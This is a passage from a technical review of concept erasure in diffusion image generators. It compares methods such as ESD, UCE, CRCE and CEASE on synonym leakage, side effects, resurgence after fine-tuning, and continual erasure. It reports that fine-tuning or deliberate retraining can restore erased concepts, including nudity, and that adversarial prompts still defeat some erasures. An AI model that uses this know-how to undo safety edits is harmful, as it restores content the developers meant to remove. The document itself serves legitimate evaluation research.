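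Zhu's description of ESD as deep removal depends on which methods ESD is compared with. Lu and colleagues also found that ESD-u resisted learned embeddings better than UCE did, but far less well than gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO, none of which Zhu tested. ESD can therefore remove a concept more deeply than UCE does and still leave much more of it recoverable than the most resistant methods do.

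## Synonyms, related concepts and side effects

Erasing a concept can remove too little or too much. After a developer erases "cat", the model may still draw a kitten when prompted for one (under-erasure), and it may also lose the ability to draw tigers (over-erasure). ESD is prone to both errors because its loss trains the model on one phrase and has no term that protects other concepts. On benchmarks that measure both errors, ESD suppresses a concept's name far better than its synonyms, but its ranking against other methods varies between benchmarks.

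### Names, synonyms and similar concepts

*EMMA* covers 206 concepts, including 79 everyday objects. It tests each object with prompts that use its name, synonyms, or a description that doesn't name it, such as a sentence about a loyal companion that wags its tail. ChatGPT wrote the synonyms and descriptions. EMMA also tests whether the model can still generate similar concepts, such as "motorbike" after "bicycle" is erased.

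Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, which has over 100 concepts and uses CLIP as the detector. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, tested 20 objects and used Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to check whether each picture showed the concept. All three groups edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD. The table shows how often their detectors found the requested object before and after the edit.

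| Test | Erased name (%) | Synonyms (%) | Similar concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EMMA* | 94.3 → 10.3 | 59.1 → 17.9 | 94.5 → 74.6 |
| Amara and colleagues | 86.5 → 24.5 | 90.2 → 50.5 | 85.0 → 65.9 |
| Xue and colleagues | 83.3 → 3.3 | 91.6 → 39.9 | 80.6 → 69.9 |

After ESD, prompts that named the erased object produced it 4% to 28% as often as before, but prompts that used synonyms produced it 30% to 56% as often. The same models also lost 13% to 22% of their ability to draw similar concepts.

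Concepts were harder to suppress when prompts described them at greater length. With EMMA's long descriptions, the object appeared in 38.3% of ESD's images, compared with 26.2% for UCE and 29.5% for MACE. The paper's text describes ESD and UCE as the best on indirect prompts, but ESD is third by these figures. For celebrities, ESD's rate was 2.1%, but the original model drew the right person from a long description only 7.5% of the time.

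Detectors make more mistakes on images from edited models. EMMA hand-labelled a sample of images and found that its object detector was 97% accurate on the original model's images but only 70% accurate on ESD's. CLIP was 52% accurate on ESD's images. EraseBench uses CLIP somewhat differently, but its exact percentages still warrant caution.

### Colours, categories and misplaced attributes

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether erasing a concept also erases more specific versions of it. The study combined each of the same 79 objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials. Each attribute can also be left out, so every object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". Erasing "car" should remove every version of a car but leave buses and chairs.

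With ESD, CLIP found the object in 32.8% of images that should no longer contain it, down from 92.7%. For concepts the edit should have preserved, CLIP found the right object in only 53.9% of images, down from 92.2%. Three other detectors gave results within about two percentage points of these. Erasure weakened as prompts moved further from the original name. For example, all the edited models in one comparison still drew a red bird after "bird" was erased.

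Erasing a broad category usually didn't remove its members. After ESD erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced one 94.0% of the time, compared with 95.7% before. The rate after erasure was lower for kitchen items (66.1%) and indoor objects (62.2%). Erasing the word "vehicle" is therefore not enough to remove all vehicles. Saha and colleagues found that erasing the more specific versions of a concept one after another worked better than erasing them all at once.

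They also found that an erased object's attributes can move to something else in the picture. After "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. With ESD, the second object took on the first object's attribute in 60.9% of images, compared with 35.0% for the original model. Attention maps suggest that this happens because the word "wooden" still influences the image, but its effect shifts to the remaining object.

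Erasure can also change how the model draws people. *EMMA* compares images of "a person" with images of men and women, and measures how much closer the "person" images are to those of men. ESD raised this gap from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the type of concept erased. *EMMA* also reports that ESD increased ethnic bias, but the paper's CLIP-based scores for Black and Asian people stayed the same or fell.

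### Pikachu and the banana

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers 33 concepts: celebrities, artistic styles, fictional characters and other intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content. It leaves out ordinary objects because few people would want to erase something as general as a car. A language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts for each concept. The benchmark detects celebrities with a face classifier, unsafe content with Q16, and the other concepts with a model that answers questions about images.

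On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ESD cut the share of images containing the erased concept from 64.9% to 14.3%. Of the seven methods tested, only Receler did better, at 8.6%. ESD also worked when the researchers translated prompts into five other European languages, cutting the average rate from 48.9% to 6.9%.

ESD preserved related concepts poorly. For each erased concept, Moon and colleagues chose the 100 dictionary words with the closest CLIP embeddings and generated ten images of each. The requested concept appeared in 59.2% of the original model's images, 53.5% of UCE's and 26.0% of ESD's, which placed ESD sixth of the seven methods.

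After ESD erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the model became surprisingly worse at generating yellow fruit. Out of ten images for each word, the number with recognisable bananas fell from eight to two, and the number with lemons fell from nine to three. Yellow birds fell only from ten to eight. Moon and colleagues suggest that these edits can remove colour features along with the character. Ten images per word are too few for precise rates, but in the wider test, the damage extended beyond fruit.

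### Why the rankings disagree

The table gives ESD's rank in each benchmark, where 1 is the best. The ranks for EMMA and for the tests by Amara et al. and Xue et al. cover only objects.

| Test | Wording used to test erasure | Rank for erasing | Rank for preserving other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Names with and without attributes | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| *EMMA* | Long descriptions | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
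| Moon and colleagues | Varied prompts | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Amara and colleagues | Synonyms | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Xue and colleagues | Unseen synonyms | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Some of this variation is expected, because the benchmarks compare ESD with different methods and use different concepts. But results for other methods also conflict. UCE preserved similar objects best in EraseBench, at 82.7%, but Xue and colleagues measured only 14.6%. Receler scored 65.4% in EraseBench and 8.7% in Xue and colleagues' tests. Differences in setup are a likely cause, as with the earlier disagreements about objects. For example, EMMA trained ESD for only 200 steps.

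In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem with a software library that runs twelve methods, including ESD, through the same tests and records every setting along with the scores. Its public leaderboard covers only the erasure of nudity so far, so it does not yet settle the disagreements about objects and characters.

### CRCE: one list to erase and one to preserve

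CRCE extends ESD to address both errors. The developer gives a language model the name of the unwanted concept, and the model returns two lists. The first contains other ways of referring to the concept, such as "puppy" for "dog". The second contains similar concepts to preserve, such as "cat" and "coyote". The model also assigns each term one of five certainty levels, which becomes a weight from 0.2 to 1.0. The developer can prompt the model to revise either list.

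At each training step, CRCE randomly picks five terms to erase and three to preserve. Leaving out the latent and timestep, the loss is

L = L_ESD + (1/5) Σ w_s ‖ε_θ(s) − target(c)‖² + (1/3) Σ w_k ‖ε_θ(k) − ε*(k)‖²

Here c is the original name, s is a term to erase, k is a term to preserve, and w_s and w_k are their weights. The expression target(c) is ESD's usual target for the name. The first sum therefore trains the model to make the same prediction for "puppy" as for the erased word "dog", and the second keeps its prediction for "cat" close to the original model's.

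Xue and colleagues use a language model because distances between CLIP embeddings are a poor guide to meaning. In CLIP's text space, "dog" is 0.42 from "cat" but 0.54 from "guide dog", so any circle around "dog" that includes "guide dog" also includes "cat". *RealEra* samples from this kind of region. When Xue and colleagues combined its sampling with CRCE's loss, unseen synonyms still produced the erased object in 62.4% of images, compared with 26.3% when they used the language model's lists.

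CRCE also did better than ESD, whose rate for unseen synonyms was 39.9%. CRCE drew similar objects correctly in 79.6% of images, almost as often as the original model. However, its rate for synonyms used in training was 12.8%, about half its rate for unseen ones, so its protection still depends partly on which words the list includes.

Xue and colleagues were promoting their own method, and their choice of ESD variant may have affected the comparison. They used ESD-x for everything because ESD-u damaged too many other concepts in early tests. ESD-u, which was the original choice for erasing objects, might have suppressed more synonyms.

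### Checks with ESD's official code

Two papers from October 2026 tested ESD with its official code or released weights, although both also promoted rival methods. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counted exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts. The total fell from 612 to 274 with ESD-x and to 113 with ESD-u. The 82% reduction for ESD-u closely matches the 2023 result.

ESD-u also changed ordinary images more than ESD-x did, with an average LPIPS distance from the original model's images of 0.436, compared with 0.330. The RASteer method left only 13 detections, with a distance of 0.304, but like SLD it works during sampling and leaves the weights unchanged. In the same test, UCE changed ordinary images more than any other method, whereas Moon and colleagues had found it changed them less than most.

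Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, studied how erasing one concept damages similar ones. They erased celebrities such as Barack Obama and checked the model's images of 50 other celebrities. Where a method allowed it, they varied the erasure strength rather than judging the method by one setting. They report that their own method balanced erasure and preservation better than ESD for celebrities, styles and characters. They also found that methods which preserve everyday scenes can still damage concepts closely related to the erased one.

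### Where a dog breed ends

All these scores depend on which concepts the researchers decide an edit should remove. Xue and colleagues include "Chihuahua" among the terms to erase along with "dog". *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) instead treats each of 100 dog breeds as a separate concept, erasing one at a time and counting any damage to the other 99 as interference. It tests UCE, SPARE (which uses self-distillation) and one other method, but not ESD.

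In one of their examples, SPARE replaced the Griffon Bruxellois, a small bearded dog, with a cat. The edit also damaged images of the similar-looking Affenpinscher but left the Australian Cattle Dog intact. Whether the damage to the Affenpinscher is an error depends on why someone wanted the edit:

- A company removing a mascot that happens to be a Griffon Bruxellois would want to keep every breed, including that one.
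- A developer removing the breed because the model draws it badly would want to keep the Affenpinscher.
- The maker of an app for people who are afraid of dogs would want all three breeds gone, and perhaps wolves too.

Choosing whether a related concept should be erased or kept can greatly change a method's score, even when the images are the same. Suppose that after an edit to erase the Griffon Bruxellois, the model draws a recognisable Griffon Bruxellois in 5% of attempts, an Affenpinscher in 20% and an Australian Cattle Dog in 80%. If the Affenpinscher should be kept, the average for the two breeds to keep is only 50%, which looks like serious over-erasure. If it should be erased, the average for the two breeds to erase is 12.5%, and the rate for the one breed to keep is 80%.

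Better training cannot settle whether such spread is acceptable, which Benitez Pereira and colleagues describe as an ethical judgment rather than a technical one. Chatthee and colleagues similarly note that "Barack Obama" could be replaced with "person" or "U.S. president", depending on how general the developer wants the result to be. Still, some results are errors for almost any purpose, such as losing bananas when removing Pikachu or still generating guide dogs after removing dogs.

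It is hard to predict which other concepts an edit will damage. Benitez Pereira and colleagues tried four measures of similarity, and none predicted the damage well across people, breeds and scenes. The link between similarity and damage was clearest when SPARE erased scenes. In 56 of 100 cases, the scene most similar to the erased one was among the five most damaged, compared with about five expected by chance. The link was weaker for breeds and people, so developers need to test the specific concepts they want to preserve.

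## What happens when an erased model is trained further

Users often fine-tune an open model on their own images, for example to teach it a product or a drawing style. A developer may also have to erase more concepts after release, when another artist or company objects. Both change the weights that the earlier erasure modified, and neither the ESD loss nor the SDD loss makes that erasure last through further training.

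### Fine-tuning on other images

Ordinary fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when the new images don't show it. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this effect concept resurgence. In separate tests, they erased 100 celebrities, Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds) and four kinds of unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on other examples from the same broad category. After erasing the celebrities, for instance, they used 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. In the object tests, the fine-tuning examples were less similar to what had been erased, and included trout, roses and oak trees.

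The table shows how often an automatic detector found the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

| Erased concept | ESD (%) | SDD (%) | MACE (%) | UCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrities | 14.4 → 95.0 | 55.6 → 96.5 | 4.2 → 39.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
| Iron Man | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Three objects | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 2.3 → 3.0 |
| Unsafe content | 54.7 → 84.0 | – | 27.5 → 31.9 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

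Fine-tuning almost completely reversed ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects. Its 95.0% for celebrities after fine-tuning is close to the 96.5% that Li and colleagues measured for the original model in a similar test. SDD's result for celebrities is less informative because SDD had left more than half of them recognisable before fine-tuning. Its result for objects is clearer because it had erased them completely, and fine-tuning brought them back in about a third of images. SDD has no figure for unsafe content because erasing that content left the model unable to generate usable images of anything.

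Iron Man mostly stayed erased, although this test used only five prompts. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, he did not return at all after ESD, while the rate for celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9%.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that resurgence with ESD increased sharply as they erased more celebrities or objects at once. They did not find this with the other methods. In tests with a single celebrity and with Iron Man, erasure lasted better when ESD trained the cross-attention layers than when it trained only the other layers, as ESD-u does. ESD-u had resisted most of the earlier probes better than ESD-x, so resistance to unusual inputs does not guarantee resistance to further training.

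Fine-tuned models occasionally drew an erased object when the prompt named something else, such as an automobile when the prompt asked for an airplane. This happened in less than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method, and in about 0.02% for ESD.

### When the concept stayed away

UCE's erasures barely changed, even though Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights for UCE, but only small LoRA adapters for most other methods. They suggest that the erasures last because UCE directly maps the concept's name to a broader term, such as "a person", in the cross-attention layers. However, UCE had removed little unsafe content before the fine-tuning, so its result for that content is not a success.

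George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, found a similar difference between ESD and UCE. They fine-tuned erased models on ten related concepts, one after another. For golf balls, these ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards. They generated 50 training images of each concept with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to remove any that contained the erased concept. The table, based on figures from the paper's supplement, shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept before and after all ten rounds.

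| Erased concept | Original (%) | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98 | 0 → 54 | 1 → 11 | 0 → 4 |
| Dog | 100 | 18 → 100 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 22 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 0 → 39 | 0 → 2 | – |
| Van Gogh's style | 98 | 8 → 44 | 31 → 53 | 0 → 13 |
| Brad Pitt | 68 | 3 → 54 | 4 → 24 | – |
| Nudity | 95 | 24 → 73 | – | 0 → 61 |

With ESD, every concept returned to some extent. UCE and Receler were more resistant, but not in every case. The supplement marks nudity as not revived after Receler, although the classifier found it in 61% of images. To count as revived, a concept also needed a CLIP score within 0.02 of the original model's, and Receler's images fell just short. That score covers the whole prompt, so it can be too low even when nudity has returned.

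Concept Ablation is hard to judge from these tests because it had often erased very little before fine-tuning. The classifier still recognised golf balls in 63% of images and Van Gogh's style in 96%. For the footballer Lionel Messi, where the edit had worked better, fine-tuning raised the rate from 24% to 44%.

### Why unrelated training can restore a concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simplified model that predicts noise by multiplying the latent by a matrix W. The erased concept occupies a set of directions C, and erasure makes the model's output zero in those directions. They prove that the fine-tuning gradient then has a part within C whose size is at least

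2√(n_t · γ)

Here n_t is the variance of the noise mixed into the latent, between 0 and 1, and γ measures the overlap between C and the directions that fine-tuning affects. For example, the bound is 0.2 at n_t = 0.25 and γ = 0.04. Even a small gradient can cause a large change in W if the fine-tuning images vary little along C, because such images only weakly constrain the weights.

They conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable, but their bound does not prove this. They define γ as the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, and it is zero whenever fine-tuning also affects a direction at right angles to C. Fine-tuning on real images almost certainly does, and the bound then does not guarantee any resurgence. It is still plausible that overlap causes resurgence, since celebrities share features such as faces and poses, and training on some can strengthen what the model needs to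 draw others.

When fine-tuning brings back an erased concept, it may be restoring old knowledge or teaching the concept again. *From Dormant to Deleted* tested this in image classifiers. Training an unlearned classifier only on retained data raised its accuracy on the forgotten examples from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the same training left accuracy at 50% in a model that had never seen those examples. The studies of image generators have no equivalent control.

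### Deliberate retraining and the 2023 claim

A user can also train a model specifically to restore a concept. *Erased or Dormant?* tested two forms of this training on ten objects and five artistic styles. ESD had reduced recognition of the objects to 0.48%, and the two forms of retraining raised it to 76.7% and 47.0%, compared with 74.9% for the original model. After UCE, they raised it from 11.2% to 48.8% and 58.3%. UCE's resistance to ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not extend to deliberate retraining. Retraining also brought back the artistic styles. Each form took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card for the one object that the researchers timed.

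These results contradict the 2023 claim that users who have the weights cannot circumvent ESD. ESD leaves no filter to switch off, but a user can train the concept back in, and may do so by accident.

Accidental resurgence also makes it less clear who is responsible for the resulting images. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether a developer must remove a concept permanently, or whether responsibility passes to a user who unknowingly brings it back. Anyone who fine-tunes an erased model needs to retest the erasure afterwards.

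### Meta-unlearning

One response is to prepare the model for retraining before releasing it. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, add a second objective to an existing erasure method. During training, the algorithm makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on the erased concept. It then adjusts the real model so that this fine-tuning works badly:

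L_meta = −L_f(θ′) − ζ[L_r(θ′) − L_r(θ)]

θ is the model's weights, and θ′ is the copy's weights after fine-tuning. L_f is the usual diffusion loss on pictures of the erased concept, L_r is the loss on ordinary pictures, and ζ is a weighting coefficient. Minimising L_meta keeps the copy bad at drawing the erased concept. It also makes fine-tuning on that concept damage the copy's ability to draw related things, an effect Gao and colleagues call self-destruction.

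For one small fine-tuning step of size τ, the objective is approximately

−L_f(θ) + τ‖g_f‖² + τζ(g_f · g_r)

where g_f and g_r are the gradients of the two losses. Making ‖g_f‖² small slows relearning, because each step then changes the weights less. Making g_f · g_r negative means that a step that improves the model's drawings of nudity makes its drawings of related subjects, such as women, worse.

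Gao and colleagues tested the method on nudity with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found nudity. The original model's percentage was 97.2%.

| Method | Before further training | After 300 steps on ordinary images | After 300 steps on explicit images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3 | 14.8 | 34.5 |
| ESD-u with meta-unlearning | 0.0 | 4.2 | 26.1 |
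| SDD | 1.4 | 18.3 | 54.2 |
| SDD with meta-unlearning | 0.0 | 7.8 | 48.6 |

Meta-unlearning worked well against ordinary fine-tuning. With ESD-u, the meta-unlearned model produced nudity less often after fine-tuning than the plain ESD-u model did before it. Meta-unlearning gave much less protection against training on explicit images, especially with SDD. It slows relearning but does not prevent it, and the tests stopped at 300 steps, so a determined user could train for longer.

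Image quality fell slightly, with FID rising from 16.01 to 16.98 for ESD-u and from 21.12 to 21.78 for SDD. Self-destruction seems to be partly temporary. After the first step of retraining a UCE model with meta-unlearning, prompts for a woman produced no human features, but female figures gradually returned over the next 11 steps, though still at low quality.

Resistance to retraining did not bring resistance to adversarial prompts. Combining meta-unlearning with RECE lowered attack success only from 64.79% to 62.68%.

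### Erasing concepts one after another

Developers rarely know in advance everything they will have to erase. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the ideal result after each request as a model that no longer draws any of the concepts erased so far but still draws everything else. Each new ESD erasure also fine-tunes the model, so it could weaken earlier erasures in the same way as a user's training.

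Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, erased 100 concepts one at a time. They did this separately for celebrities, artistic styles, and a mixture of objects and characters. The table gives recognition rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after all 100 erasures. FID, measured after the celebrity erasures, compares images generated from ordinary captions with the original model's images. SPEED is an earlier closed-form method, and CEASE is the method Wu and colleagues propose.

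| Method | Erased celebrities (%) | Other celebrities (%) | Erased objects and characters (%) | Other objects and characters (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 78.6 | 0 |
| ESD-x | 23.0 | 12.9 | 28.9 | 27.7 | 61.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 50.7 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 5.7 | 66.2 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 11.8 | 71.0 | 46.2 |

Concept Ablation removed all the celebrities, including those it was supposed to keep. ESD left more of the erased concepts recognisable but still severely damaged the others. By the end, it generated the erased objects and characters about as often as those it was supposed to keep. The same happened with artistic styles, where the average CLIP score fell from 28.3 to 20.0 for the erased styles and from 28.2 to 20.1 for the others.

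These figures cannot show how much later edits weakened earlier ones, because the 23.0% for erased celebrities could include both those whom later training brought back and those whom ESD never fully removed. The result also varied greatly between similar models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ESD left 79.2% of the erased celebrities recognisable and 58.2% of the others. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Concept Ablation was more consistent, with about 2% for both groups.

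A long sequence of erasures can also degrade what the model generates in place of an erased concept. After 100 erasures with several closed-form methods, a prompt for Tom Cruise produced noise instead of the intended portrait of an ordinary person.

### How CEASE limits the damage

Wu and colleagues trace this damage to small side effects that add up. Each closed-form edit slightly changes the cross-attention output for words it was not meant to affect. If 100 edits each shift a word's output by 0.01, the total shift is 1 when all the shifts are in the same direction, but only √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 when they are all at right angles to one another.

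CEASE adds two constraints to SPEED. The first prevents any edit from changing the model's response to the shared replacement, such as "person", because every edit uses that word and could otherwise change the response slightly. The second applies when earlier edits have substantially affected the current target. It removes any part of the new edit that points in the main directions of the earlier edits.

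Protecting the replacement word helped more than the second constraint. After 100 celebrity erasures, it lowered FID from 107.2 to 48.6 on its own, while the second constraint alone lowered it to 59.7 and both together lowered it to 46.2. The tradeoff was slightly weaker erasure, with 3.5% of the erased celebrities still recognised, compared with 0.3% for SPEED. Each request took about 13 seconds.

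CEASE was much weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it left 34.2% of the erased celebrities recognisable. Wu and colleagues also leave newer architectures such as FLUX, and training-based methods such as ESD, to later work. Developers who expect a series of erasure requests could therefore use CEASE instead of ESD, but it does not yet make repeated ESD training safe.
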